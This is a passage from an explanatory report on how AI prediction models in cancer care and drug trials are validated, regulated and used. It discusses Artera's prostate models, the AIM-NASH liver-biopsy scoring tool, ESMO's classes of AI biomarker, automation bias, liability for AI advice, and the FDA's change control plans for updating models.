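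MINDACT, a breast cancer trial with results from 2016, tested whether a signature based on the activity of 70 genes could guide chemotherapy decisions. Researchers randomised only the women for whom the signature and ordinary clinical criteria disagreed, using one or the other to decide whether each woman had chemotherapy. Among women at high clinical but low genetic risk, 94.7% of those who had no chemotherapy were alive without distant metastasis after five years, 1.5 percentage points fewer than with chemotherapy. Not all women would accept that difference to avoid chemotherapy.

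A better result in the model's arm of a trial doesn't prove that the model's recommendations are good. If a drug helps every patient by 10 points, and doctors prescribe it to 60% of patients with the model but 40% without it, the model's arm will average 2 points better even if its recommendations are random.

Such trials can also find no benefit from a plausible method. The SHIVA trial (2015) randomly assigned 195 people with advanced cancer to either a drug matched by fixed rules to their tumour's molecular changes or a treatment their doctor chose. The median time before the cancer grew or the patient died was 2.3 months with matching and 2.0 months without (hazard ratio 0.88, 95% interval 0.65 to 1.19). The COAG warfarin trial also found no overall advantage to using genetic data to choose doses. Neither method was a foundation model, but both had a good biological rationale, as most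 current models do.

### Artera's hormone therapy model and the RTOG 9408 trial

Men with prostate cancer that has not spread often have radiotherapy. Adding some months of hormone therapy, which blocks the effects of testosterone, lowers the risk of distant metastasis, but it can cause hot flushes, sexual problems, muscle loss and osteoporosis. Most of these men never develop metastases with radiotherapy alone, and doctors can't easily tell who needs hormone therapy.

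Spratt, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Predictive Model for Hormone Therapy Use in Prostate Cancer*, built a model for this decision with the company Artera. One part learned to represent tissue from over 2.5 million pieces of slide images from four trials, without outcome data. A second part combined these representations with clinical data from 2,024 men in two of the trials. In one, every man received hormone therapy, and in the other, none did. The model therefore learned about the effect of hormone therapy by comparing men across trials, who may have differed in other ways, so it had to be tested in a trial that had randomised hormone therapy.

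The RTOG 9408 trial assigned men to radiotherapy alone or with four months of hormone therapy. The team froze the model and ran it on slides from 1,594 of the 1,974 men. Median follow-up was 14.9 years. The model classified 34% of the men whose slides it analyzed as model-positive.

| | Metastasis within 15 years, radiotherapy alone | With hormone therapy | Reduction in points (95% interval) | Hazard ratio (95% interval) |
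|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model-positive (543 men) | 14.4% | 4.0% | 10.5 (5.4 to 15.5) | 0.34 (0.19 to 0.63) |
| Model-negative (1,051 men) | 7.4% | 6.9% | 0.5 (−2.8 to 3.7) | 0.92 (0.59 to 1.43) |

The interaction was significant (p = 0.01). The ratio of the hazard ratios was 0.34/0.92 = 0.37, with a rough 95% interval of 0.18 to 0.78, so the relative effect of hormone therapy very probably differed between the groups. Hormone therapy also reduced deaths from prostate cancer more in model-positive men (from 12.7% to 2.6%) than in the others (from 6.5% to 5.3%).

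This is unusually good evidence for a tissue model, but it has gaps. Spratt and colleagues conclude that most men with intermediate-risk cancer did not benefit from hormone therapy, but the interval for model-negative men is compatible with the therapy preventing up to 37 metastases per 1,000 men, a benefit many patients would want. The team found no significant interaction for overall survival (p = 0.23). That is unsurprising because 78% of the deaths had other causes, but it leaves open whether choosing treatment by the model helps men live longer. The paper describes the two statisticians who ran the validation as independent, although both list Artera as their affiliation. The evidence also comes from one trial, RTOG 9408, whereas Simon and colleagues asked for confirmation in another.

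A related model is meant to help men with high-risk cancer choose between 4 and 28 months of hormone therapy. *Development and Validation of an Artificial Intelligence Digital Pathology Biomarker* (April 2025) describes training the model on six trials and testing it on 1,192 men from a seventh, RTOG 9202. According to Artera's *PCF Scientific Retreat Poster 2023* (2023), it identified 34% of men as able to "safely avoid" the longer course. This was another reanalysis of stored samples, and it does not confirm the RTOG 9408 result because it tested a different model and a different treatment choice.

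### Too few African American men

The RTOG 9408 analysis included 306 African American men, about a fifth of the total and a higher share than among US men with localised prostate cancer. Spratt and colleagues said this was still too few to test the model separately in African American men. At the trial's average risk of about 8%, roughly 24 of them would have developed metastases, and the researchers would have had to divide those cases among four combinations of treatment and model result.

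Artera's prognostic model, which estimates risk regardless of treatment, has the same problem. Artera's poster on a trial of 318 men reported that the score was clearly associated with outcomes in men who weren't African American (p < 0.001). The association was weaker among the 83 African American men (p = 0.06), but only five events occurred in that group.

The FDA found a more worrying difference when it reviewed the prognostic model. Among men in the low-risk category, 9.0% of African American men developed metastases within ten years, compared with 2.9% of other men. The model still ranked African American men correctly, since 35.6% of those in the high-risk category developed metastases. But a "low risk" result may mean a higher risk for them than for other men, and a man who receives it might decline treatment he would otherwise have chosen. The study included only 72 African American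 men, so chance could explain much of the gap. The FDA describes the categories as validated in both groups but tells doctors to keep the small number in mind.

### What the FDA authorised

On 31 July 2025 the FDA (2025) granted Artera's De Novo request for ArteraAI Prostate. The authorised product estimates the ten-year risks of distant metastasis and of death from prostate cancer for men aged 55 or over who are candidates for curative treatment or active surveillance. It does not predict who benefits from hormone therapy. Its stated purpose is "to assist physicians with prognostic risk-based decisions along with other clinicopathological factors". The software estimates risk from slides alone, and if a laboratory enters clinical data, it only prints them on the report.

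The main clinical study covered 886 patients at three US sites. Metastases developed within ten years in 28.1% of patients in the high-risk category and 3.3% in the low-risk one, compared with 8.1% overall. The FDA concluded from this that the device "may help" to reduce under- and overtreatment, and that its probable benefits outweigh its risks. The agency did not require evidence that men live longer or suffer fewer side effects when their doctors use the device. In May 2026 the FDA (2026) cleared ArteraAI Breast in the same device category, this time based on substantial equivalence.

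The RTOG 9408 result belongs to a different model from the one the FDA authorised, with different inputs, and that model is used to answer a different question. But a doctor who reads that the FDA has authorised ArteraAI Prostate could easily assume that the agency reviewed the hormone therapy prediction.

### What doctors and patients did with the result

ASTuTE, an Australian trial, uses the commercial version of the test, which reports the prognosis and the predicted benefit from hormone therapy. *Artificial Intelligence impact on decision-making regarding short-term ADT with prostate radiotherapy* (Wegener, Ng and colleagues, 2026) reports on the first 200 of a planned 800 men. Each man and his doctor decided about hormone therapy, saw the test result, and decided again.

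In ASTuTE, the decision about hormone therapy changed after the test in 55 of 200 cases (27.5%). Of the 74 men who had planned to take hormones, 52 dropped them, while only 3 of the other 126 added them. That is a large effect on behaviour, but even a wrong test will change decisions if doctors believe it. The trial also had no control group, so some men might have changed their minds at a second consultation anyway. The company that ran the clinics paid for the trial and worked with Artera on it, and two of the paper's authors work at Artera. Results on quality of life and metastasis will come later.

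The model classified only 15% of these men as positive, compared with 34% in RTOG 9408. Different patients, newer biopsies or changes to the test could explain the gap. More surprisingly, 17 of the 30 model-positive men did not receive hormone therapy. Of the 13 whose predicted ten-year risk of metastasis was below 3%, 12 declined it.

Those men may well have been right. If a man's risk of metastasis without hormones is 2.5% and the treatment removes about two thirds of it, as in RTOG 9408, his risk falls by about 1.7 percentage points. Around 60 men like him would have to take hormones to prevent one metastasis, compared with about ten model-positive men in the old trial. Wegener and colleagues add that modern, higher doses of radiation may leave less for hormone therapy to improve. A valid predictive biomarker can therefore become less useful as the rest of the treatment improves.

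### AIM-NASH: a model that helps to judge the drug

Pathologists use AIM-NASH to score liver samples in drug trials for MASH, a severe form of fatty liver disease formerly called NASH. Trials use the scores to decide who may enrol and often whether the drug has worked. Pathologists often disagree on the scores. In the developer's tests, two pathologists gave the same inflammation grade to only 45% of samples.

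The European Medicines Agency's *Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2025) accepts the model as an aid to a single central pathologist in phase 2 and phase 3 trials, with slides from one type of scanner. The main study used 1,501 biopsies from three drug trials. Expert panels supplied the reference scores, and the developer, PathAI, compared them with the scores of pathologists working with and without the model. The measure was kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

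κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

If two readers agree on 80% of slides and would agree on 60% by chance, κ = 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. The study used a weighted κ, which gives partial credit when ratings are close but not identical.

| Feature | Agreement with the panel, pathologist alone | Pathologist with AIM-NASH |
|---|---|---|
| Fat | 0.674 | 0.677 |
| Inflammation | 0.297 | 0.419 |
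| Ballooning (swollen liver cells) | 0.414 | 0.563 |
| Scarring (fibrosis) | 0.645 | 0.653 |

The model clearly helped with the two features that pathologists find hardest and made almost no difference to the other two. It was somewhat worse than pathologists at recognising mild scarring, and the study contained few mild cases. The European Medicines Agency could not tell whether this weakness was systematic or due to chance.

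The pathologist has to check that the sample is usable, look for other findings, and accept or reject each score. But in the validation study, the procedure for rejecting a score applied only when the pathologist disagreed by two grades or more. Disagreements that large occurred in less than 2% of cases, and one-grade disagreements in 15% to 22%. A one-stage improvement in scarring is a common endpoint in these trials, so the model's score could be kept despite the pathologist's disagreement in the cases that decide a trial's result. The model alone agreed with the panels almost as closely as pathologists using the model did. Human review probably catches large errors, but it doesn't seem to add much accuracy.

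In December 2025, the FDA qualified AIM-NASH, the first AI tool it had qualified for drug development, and it holds pathologists fully responsible for the final interpretation (FDA, 2025). The FDA may have been more cautious than the European agency about how many pathologists are needed. According to the trade report *FDA Qualifies First AI Drug Development Tool*, the model should join the existing system of two pathologists and a tie-breaker without replacing any of them, but PathAI (2025) says the tool "allows a single pathologist" to do the assessment. A company planning one trial for both regulators should first confirm with the FDA how many pathologists it requires.

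### When a new reading reverses a trial's result

PathAI's *A New Path Forward* describes WAYFIND, a phase 2 trial of a three-drug combination in people with cirrhosis due to MASH. The combination missed its endpoint for scarring when pathologists read the biopsies, but met it when PathAI had the same biopsies reread with the model. PathAI argues that using the model from the start could have sped up approval.

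More accurate reading can reveal a real effect because reading errors shrink the measured difference between drug and placebo. Suppose scarring improves in 40% of patients on a drug and 20% on placebo. A reader who recognises 70% of real improvements, and wrongly reports improvement in 20% of the other patients, will record improvement in 40% of the drug group and 30% of the placebo group, which is half the true difference. A reader with 90% sensitivity and 10% false positives will record 42% and 26%, a difference of 16 percentage points out of the true 20. If the drug does nothing and readers don't know who received it, both readers should on average find no difference.

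But this only works if the company chooses the reading method before seeing the results. A company that reads the biopsies twice and reports the better result gives an ineffective drug two chances to look effective. WAYFIND's second reading is a good reason to use the model in the next trial, but it isn't much evidence that this combination works.

Even a perfectly accurate score measures only tissue. *AI-based automation of enrollment criteria and endpoint assessment in clinical trials* reports that the model's continuous scores predicted progression-free survival in people with advanced scarring. Companies still have to run longer trials to find out whether a drug that improves the score also helps patients live longer.

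### Reporting standards

Four sets of recommendations help readers judge such studies. None is law, though journals often ask authors to follow them.

- TRIPOD+AI (2024) is a 27-item checklist for studies that develop or test a prediction model. Authors report where the data came from, how they handled missing values, how well the model performed, what they did about fairness, and whether others can get the data and code.
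- PROBAST+AI (2025) is for people who assess those studies. They look for bias in the choice of patients, predictors, outcomes and analysis, and ask whether the study fits the intended use.
- DECIDE-AI (2022) covers the first, small-scale use of a model in live care. Authors describe the users, how the model fitted into their work, how often they followed it, and any errors or harm.
- CONSORT-AI (2020) adds 14 items to the usual checklist for randomised trials. Authors state the model's version, how they dealt with poor-quality inputs, how people used the output, and what mistakes the model made.

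A study can follow its reporting checklist perfectly and find that the model is useless. Good reporting also doesn't change the kind of evidence a study provides. If a study reports a high AUC and fully follows TRIPOD+AI, it is still only evidence that the model predicts correctly, not that acting on its predictions helps patients.

### When is a randomised trial of the model worth it?

A new trial of Artera's hormone therapy model, which the FDA has not authorised, would not produce results until the 2040s, when the version of the model and the radiotherapy it tested would be outdated. The trial would need about 2,300 model-negative men to show that skipping hormone therapy raises their 15-year risk of metastasis by less than 3 percentage points, assuming a 7% risk and the usual 80% power.

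Both waiting for more evidence and using the model without it could harm patients. In ASTuTE, the share of men choosing hormone therapy fell from 37% to 12.5%. If 10,000 men a year took the test with the same effect, about 2,450 fewer would have hormone therapy. If the model is right, these men avoid months of side effects without losing any protection. If it is wrong and skipping the therapy raises their risk of metastasis by 3 percentage points, about 74 more men a year will develop metastases. A randomised trial with stored slides already supports the model, so the sensible next step is probably to confirm the result in a second finished trial and to follow the men in ASTuTE closely.

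A new trial is much easier to justify when no finished trial has compared the same treatments, when the model would withhold a drug that works on average, and when outcomes come quickly. COAG's main comparison needed only four weeks of treatment per patient, and the trial revealed a problem for Black patients that the formula's accuracy on past data had not. A model that picks drugs for advanced cancer could be tested nearly as fast, because many of these tumours grow within months.

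Hospitals that already plan to install a model can also reduce the cost by introducing it at different clinics in random order and using the clinics still waiting as the comparison group. The comparison has to happen early, because once doctors are convinced that a model works, few will agree to treat half their patients without it.

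## What do clinicians ask for beyond regulatory approval?

Doctors don't have to use a model just because a regulator has authorised it, and many want evidence that the regulator didn't require. Hekler and Buettner cite an analysis of 521 AI devices authorised by the FDA, only 22 of which had been tested in a randomised trial. Professional societies have therefore begun to set out what their members should expect of a model. These requirements aren't law, but hospitals and insurers can adopt them as their own conditions.

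### ESMO's classes of biomarker

In November 2025 the European Society for Medical Oncology (ESMO), a professional body for cancer doctors, published minimum requirements for using AI-based biomarkers in routine care. *ESMO basic requirements for AI-based biomarkers in oncology (EBAI)*, by Aldea, Salto-Tellez and colleagues, describes how a panel of 37 experts agreed on the requirements over four rounds of discussion and anonymous voting, with consensus set at 75% agreement or more. The panel considers regulatory authorisation necessary but not sufficient, and asks for more evidence for a model the harder its output is for a human expert to check.

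| ESMO class | What the model does | Example | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Measures an established biomarker from the data a human expert would use | Share of tumour cells that carry the protein PD-L1 | Agreement with at least two experts, who see neither the model's results nor each other's |
| B | Predicts an established biomarker from a different kind of data | A mutation in the gene EGFR, from a routine slide | Comparison with the standard test, on good retrospective data |
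| C1 | Gives a new prognostic score, learned from patients' outcomes | Risk of recurrence, from a slide | Comparison with several validated prognostic markers, on good retrospective data |
| C2 | Gives a new predictive score, learned from patients' outcomes | Benefit from immunotherapy, from a CT scan | Comparison of at least two treatment groups, and a prospective trial if the treatment is new |

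The hypothetical slide model that selects patients for drug A would be in class C2. In every class, the developer has to test the model on an independent group of patients and show that results hold across scanners and laboratory protocols. Doctors shouldn't use the model for cancer types or sample types that the tests didn't include. ESMO also wants developers to report calibration, and for C2 it suggests checking calibration within each treatment arm, which is more specific than the FDA's draft guidance.

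The panel recommends fairness but does not require it, partly because early evaluations may not always address it. That is a weak argument in a document about biomarkers that are ready for routine use. Explainability is also optional, although the panel recommends checks for misleading shortcuts, such as deleting the tumour from the image to see whether performance falls.

The letters are unrelated to the EU's legal risk classes, which Aldea and colleagues do not describe reliably. They suggest that class C biomarkers may fall into class D of the EU diagnostics regulation, but the rules they cite concern infections, blood groups and tissue typing. They also put class C in the FDA's highest risk class, although ArteraAI Prostate, a prognostic model, came to market through the De Novo route, which is for low- and moderate-risk devices.

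### Where the panel hesitated

Class B models are mostly meant for pre-screening, where the danger is a false negative. Suppose 150 of 1,000 lung cancer patients have an EGFR mutation, and a slide model has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. Of the 780 patients who test negative on the model, 765 have no mutation, so its negative predictive value is 98%. But the other 15 do have the mutation, and they are a tenth of the patients who could have had a drug that targets it. ESMO therefore wants the standard test to confirm every negative result, unless the developer has shown that the model is at least as good as that test.

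A model called EAGLE avoids the problem. It predicts EGFR mutations from slides and reduces the need for a separate rapid test, but every patient still gets full sequencing. Its developers also ran a "silent" trial, in which the model analyzed real cases as they arrived. A majority of the panel wanted such a trial for class B models in general, but the majority was too small for consensus.

For at least the next one to two years, ESMO also asks for retrospective evidence about patients' outcomes if a developer wants a class B model to replace the molecular test. Even when a model's error rates match those of standard assays, 28.6% of the experts would recommend a confirmatory test before treatment. Slide models cannot yet replace the molecular test for drugs that work only against the G12C variant of the gene KRAS, because they can predict that KRAS is mutated but not which mutation it has.

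The panel also disagreed about C2 models for treatments already in use. It reached consensus on a prospective trial when the treatment is new, but only a majority thought one might be needed for standard therapies. The alternative is to reuse finished trials, or hospital records with statistical adjustment for differences between treated and untreated patients. Reanalysing a randomised trial, as with Artera's hormone therapy model, keeps the protection of randomisation, whereas adjustment can only account for recorded differences.

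For prognostic models, ESMO recommends decision curve analysis, which asks whether using the model would beat treating everyone or no one. It needs t, the lowest chance of response at which a patient would accept the treatment:

net benefit = true positives/N − (false positives/N) × t/(1 − t)

Suppose 250 of 1,000 patients would respond, and the model flags 300 patients, of whom 150 respond. If t, the lowest chance of response that justifies treatment, is 20%, each unnecessary treatment subtracts a quarter of what a correct one adds. The model's net benefit is then 0.15 − 0.15 × 0.25 = 0.11, compared with 0.06 for treating everyone. If the drug is so mild that a 5% chance justifies it, treating everyone has the higher net benefit, at 0.21 compared with 0.14 for the model. The calculation assumes that doctors do exactly what the model recommends, so Aldea and colleagues go too far when they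 write that this analysis determines whether using the biomarker would improve outcomes.

### Checking the model on local samples

A model can meet all these requirements and still fail in a particular laboratory. *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Decision-Making* (Patil, Jha and colleagues, 2026) cites the Epic Sepsis Model, which uses health records to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Its developer had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but Andrew Wong and colleagues found an AUC of 0.63 when they tested it at a Michigan hospital system in 2021.

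Before a laboratory reports results from a test that the FDA has cleared or approved, the US law CLIA requires it to show on its own premises that it can match the manufacturer's accuracy, precision and reportable range. This check, called verification, is less extensive than establishing the performance of a test that the laboratory designed itself.

Professional bodies put numbers on such checks, mostly in guidance that predates foundation models:

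- For tissue stains that predict response to a drug, the College of American Pathologists generally recommends at least 20 positive and 20 negative samples, with at least 90% agreement.
- For slide scanners, it recommends at least 60 cases. The same pathologist reads each case on glass and on screen, at least two weeks apart, and the laboratory investigates if agreement is below 95%.
- For software that scores the breast cancer protein HER2, it tells laboratories to compare the results with another validated method before clinical use.
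- For tumour sequencing, the college and the Association for Molecular Pathology suggest at least 59 samples. If all 59 are right, the laboratory can be 95% confident that the test is right at least 95% of the time, because 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.05. They also expect each laboratory to validate its own analysis software.

Samples of this size reveal little besides gross failures. A model with a true sensitivity of only 80% on local slides still has about a 21% chance of detecting at least 18 of 20 positive slides.

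Tools in ESMO's class C are harder for the laboratory to check. It can compare a PD-L1 score with a pathologist's and a predicted mutation with sequencing, but it has no quick way to check a ten-year risk of metastasis. It can test whether repeated scans give the same score and whether local scores are distributed much as they were in the developer's study, but it would still rely on the developer for the link between score and outcome.

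Many hospitals may be unable to validate AI models themselves. In 2024 Robert Califf, then head of the FDA, doubted that any US health system could validate an AI algorithm used in care, MedTech Dive reported. Keith Dreyer of Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, said the group has 2,000 scanners and "none of them are the same".

### What doctors and patients say they want

The American Medical Association, the largest US doctors' organisation, surveyed nearly 1,200 physicians in 2024 and published the results in early 2025. Two thirds used AI in some form, up from 38% a year earlier, though this includes office work such as drafting notes. 47% ranked more oversight first among regulatory actions that would increase their trust. According to Hekler and Buettner, more than 90% wanted information about how a tool makes decisions, whether it works, how its developer manages bias, and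 how it performed in validation. FDA clearance may provide little of this information.

Patients care more about who is in charge. In a Pew Research Center survey of 11,004 US adults, 60% said they would be uncomfortable if their doctor relied on AI for diagnosis and treatment. Whether patients would give up accuracy for an explanation depends heavily on how researchers ask. In one study that Hekler and Buettner cite, 57.8% of participants were uncomfortable with an unexplainable system even though it was over 98% accurate. In a survey about dermatology, 41.6% of patients would not rely on AI if neither they nor their doctor could trace its decision. But when members of UK citizens' juries had to choose between accuracy and explanation in healthcare, 86% to 92% chose accuracy. The jury results are probably the better guide, because jurors had to consider how much accuracy they would give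 up for an explanation.

All of these surveys covered AI in medicine broadly or in specialties other than oncology, so they are only indirect evidence of what an oncologist would refuse to act on. The ESMO vote on confirmatory tests is more directly relevant, but the voters were a few dozen selected experts.

The AMA's 2026 position on the FDA is fairly close to the agency's own thinking. In a response on generative AI, AMA leaders called for risk-based oversight that protects patients and still supports innovation. Existing AMA guidance calls for validation and oversight in proportion to the harm a system might cause. In June 2026 the association's delegates added that AI should assist physicians and remain under their oversight. The AMA will also work with specialty societies, regulators and developers on standards for validation and explainability in decision-support software. The AMA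 is therefore asking for something that ESMO's panel left optional. It has a professional interest in keeping physicians in charge. That doesn't make it wrong, but the claim that physician oversight protects patients still needs evidence.

### Why a doctor in the loop may not catch the error

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even when other information contradicts it. Experiments have found many cases of this and of the opposite error, ignoring correct advice.

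Rosbach and colleagues (2025) asked 28 pathology specialists to estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI advice. The advice improved their estimates overall, but the specialists also abandoned correct estimates in favour of wrong advice at a rate of 7%. Time pressure didn't make this more frequent, though it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

Training doesn't remove automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice. Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of AI training. Doctors who saw only correct advice from a language model scored 84.9% on diagnostic cases, while those who saw advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. The EU AI Act will require developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can remain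 aware of automation bias. Awareness may not be enough, since the doctors in this trial had presumably heard of automation bias during their training.

Goh and colleagues (2024) found the opposite error among 50 US doctors, who scored a median of 76% on diagnostic reasoning with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it. The model alone scored about 16 points higher than the unaided doctors, so those with access to it made little use of good advice. Across 106 experiments in many fields, Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to improve performance when the person alone was better than the AI, and to worsen it when the AI alone was better.

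### A better model and a worse team

Suppose a doctor picks the right treatment for 800 of 1,000 patients, and a model does so for 850. The doctor decides first, then sees the model's choice and may switch to it. When they disagree, the doctor switches in 60% of the cases where the model is wrong but only 30% of those where it is right.

| Who is right at first | Patients | Right after the doctor sees the model |
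|---|---|---|
| Both | 700 | 700 |
| Only the doctor | 100 | 40 |
| Only the model | 150 | 45 |
| Neither | 50 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 785 |

The team gets 785 right, fewer than either alone. If the doctor always knew whom to believe, it would get 950.

In this example, the team does worse than the doctor alone only if the doctor switches more than one and a half times as often when the model is wrong as when it is right. This could happen if the model fails on unusual tumours, where the doctor is right but unsure, and the doctor is confident when wrong. But with the switching rates from the 2026 experiment on 46 physicians, the same team would get about 843 right without citations and 851 with them. Both results are better than the doctor alone, but neither is meaningfully better than the model alone.

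We can't work out how accurate a person and a model are together from their separate accuracies, so the FDA asks companies to evaluate them together. A company might have each doctor judge the same cases with and without the model, several weeks apart. It should then report the overall score, how often doctors accept correct advice, and how often they reject wrong advice.

The test also needs enough errors to measure the second rate. If the model is right 85% of the time, 200 cases contain only about 30 mistakes. Researchers can add more, as Qazi and colleagues did. But doctors who see the model fail often will probably trust it less than they would on a ward where it fails once a week, so the test may make the team look safer than it is.

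### Who answers for the decision?

In the United States, the doctor usually bears legal responsibility for treatment decisions. Patients can win a malpractice case if care fell below the professional standard and this harmed them, whether or not a model was involved. Courts have decided very few cases about AI advice, so lawyers mostly reason from that general rule. Under it, a doctor who follows an unusual recommendation is more exposed to liability than one who ignores it and gives standard care.

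Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) studied how jurors might judge doctors who receive AI advice. They showed 2,000 US adults cases in which a patient came to harm after a doctor had received such advice. Participants judged doctors less harshly if they had accepted advice to give standard care, but showed no similar leniency to those who had rejected advice to depart from it. Standard care can also change. ArteraAI's test is already in the guidelines of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, an alliance of US cancer centres, and a doctor who overrides a test that guidelines recommend may one day have to justify doing so.

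The Federation of State Medical Boards, whose members license US doctors, advised in 2024 that doctors remain responsible when they use AI and should be ready to explain why they followed or overrode its recommendation.

Doctors and hospitals want developers to take on more of this responsibility. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups told the FDA in October 2026 that the makers of these devices should be accountable for their safety and performance, because the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. In an earlier letter, the American Hospital Association asked the agency for evaluation standards that apply to vendors and developers (AHA, 2025). The argument for developer accountability is strongest for models like those in ESMO's class C, whose predictions neither a doctor nor a local laboratory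 can check.

In the US, a patient harmed by a companion diagnostic may find it easier to sue the doctor than the developer. In 2008 the Supreme Court held that federal law blocks many state-law claims against makers of devices with premarket approval, and most companion diagnostics have had that approval. Makers of cleared devices generally lack this protection.

In the EU, a new product liability directive covers software, including AI, placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Patients will have to prove only that a defective product harmed them, not that the developer was negligent. Courts can presume a defect when the technical evidence is too complex for the patient to prove one. They will still judge whether the doctor was negligent under national law.

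Aldea and colleagues add that EU data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. They conclude that patients must know when a high-impact model plays a part in their treatment. The German Medical Association's ethics committee asks for explicit consent when AI replaces a physician's judgement, unless a clinician has checked that the output is plausible. It is hard to say how a clinician would check the output of a model that predicts a drug's benefit from patterns no pathologist can see.

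## How is a model kept reliable after it enters use?

A doctor who can't check a model's prediction has to rely on tests done before the model went on sale. Those tests used the patients, equipment and treatments of their time. As these change, the predictions of a model that isn't updated can get worse.

### What changes after release

Better treatments can make a correct risk estimate out of date. ArteraAI Breast reports a woman's ten-year risk of metastasis as the rate among earlier patients with similar scores, whose cancers dated from 2006 to 2019. According to the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, this rate was 27.7% in the highest of four score ranges. If a new drug halved the risk for everyone, the true rate in that range would be about 14%, but the report would still give 27.7%. The AUC wouldn't reveal the error because it measures only how well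 the scores rank patients by risk.

Switching scanners could also change a model's result for a few of a hospital's patients near the cut-off between risk categories. Artera tested 50 breast samples, including some chosen because they were borderline, with 15 scans of each on two types of scanner. On the Philips scanner, three samples did not get the same risk category every time, and one was low-risk in 53% of scans and high-risk in the rest. If the FDA lists the samples in the same order for both scanners, as seems likely from the scores, those three usually got the opposite category on the Leica scanner.

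Software updates can change a model's output even when its parameters stay fixed. Wang and colleagues gave ordinary medical questions to one language model on a standard set-up, then on two processors with different software. The output differed for about 26% of questions in one collection and 46% in another. Some of these differences may be only in wording, and the comparison doesn't show which answers were better. A slide model that returns a single score is probably less sensitive, because small differences can't build up from word to word, but its laboratory still has to check whether the scores change.

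There seems to be no well-documented case of a genomic or tissue-slide model losing accuracy in routine use. That could mean these models stay accurate, or that few hospitals check. The closest evidence comes from models that use health records. In 2017 Davis and colleagues took seven models of acute kidney injury, built on 2003 admissions to US veterans' hospitals, and tested them on patients from the following nine years. The models ranked patients by risk about as well as before, but they increasingly overestimated the risk.

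### Freezing the model or planning its changes

In pivotal trials, the late-stage trials used to support a drug's approval, the European Medicines Agency does not accept models that keep learning from new data. A company that wants to change a model during the trial must go back to the regulator and amend the statistical analysis plan. Once someone has opened the dataset, any unplanned change to the model makes the results unsuitable for confirming that the drug works.

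Suppose a model selects 300 patients for a trial, learns from their results, and selects 300 more by different rules. The trial's results would then combine two versions of the model, and neither version would be supported by data from all 600 patients. The agency is more flexible about models that sort reports of side effects after approval. These may keep learning as long as the company validates and monitors them.

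For devices on the US market, Congress chose a different approach, which the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* describes. A device maker can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can later make the changes in it without a new submission. The legal basis is binding, but the advice on what to put in a plan is not. The current version is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which followed a December 2024 version. The FDA recommends three parts:

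- **Description of modifications:** each planned change, how often it will happen, whether software or people will carry it out, and whether every hospital gets the same version.
- **Modification protocol:** how the company will manage data, retrain the model, test it against pass marks set in advance, and release the update.
- **Impact assessment:** the benefits and risks of the changes, and how the company will reduce the risks.

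For the hypothetical slide model with a cut-off of 70, a plan might cover an update to support one new type of scanner. The company would scan 300 slides on both the old and the new scanner, and could release the update only if at least 97% of the slides scored on the same side of the cut-off both times. If only 285 slides (95%) did, the update would fail. Releasing it anyway would depart from the plan, and such a departure generally makes the device "adulterated and misbranded" and therefore illegal to sell.

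A plan can also cover retraining on more data of the same type, or improving the model for a group within the original patient population. It cannot change the device's intended use, so it would be hard to include a lower cut-off, which would give the drug to more patients.

The FDA is willing to consider devices that update themselves, but in practice the changes are more modest. ArteraAI Breast is locked, and its plan covers only new scanners and file formats. The plan for ArteraAI Prostate also concerns new scanners. Most such changes replace one locked version with another. The European Medicines Agency's policy is meant to protect the evidence from a trial, while the FDA's lets a product on sale stay up to date, and a company may well have to follow both.

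*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (2026) describes a plan that did allow retraining for Fibresolve, a model that helps diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, the disease that rentosertib is meant to treat. The updated model had to meet the same targets for overall sensitivity and specificity as the original. Keeping the targets fixed prevents a gradual decline. If each update could be up to 2 percentage points worse than the one before, five updates could lose 10 points and still pass every test. For subgroups of patients, however, the developers compared the new version only with the previous one.

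Few companies use these plans. Dabek and colleagues found them for 43 (5.4%) of the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 (reported in Eglovitch, 2026, *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*). Public documents for 72% of those 43 devices mentioned all four elements that the team looked for: a list of changes, a protocol, an impact assessment and a way of notifying users. Use may be growing, since the consultancy Innolitics' *2025 Year in Review* counts plans for 30 (10.2%) of 295 clearances in 2025. Dabek and colleagues call the low uptake a missed opportunity, but they don't know the reason for it. One likely reason is that a company has to know what it will change next, and how to test those changes, before it has sold the first version.

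### When the foundation model changes

When a new version of a foundation model comes out, its representations change. A predictor that a company trained on the old representations doesn't fit the new ones, even if the new version is better at every task, so the company has to retrain and retest the predictor. A company with its own copy of the foundation model can keep using the old version. A company that pays for access over the internet needs a contract that guarantees a fixed version and enough notice to test the next one, because the provider could alter or withdraw the model.

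A change control plan is unlikely to help much with replacing a foundation model, because the FDA wants specific changes that the company can verify, and nobody can specify a model that doesn't exist yet. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* (2026) also warns that a plan doesn't give blanket permission for "unrestricted model replacement". The EU AI Act has a similar exception for changes that the developer defined in advance, but *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act doesn't specify how detailed the definition must be.

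When a drug trial uses a third-party model for a high-risk purpose, the European Medicines Agency expects the supplier to have provided details of the model's development through a qualification procedure. The supplier of a general-purpose foundation model may see little reason to do that for one company's trial.

### Monitoring, step by step

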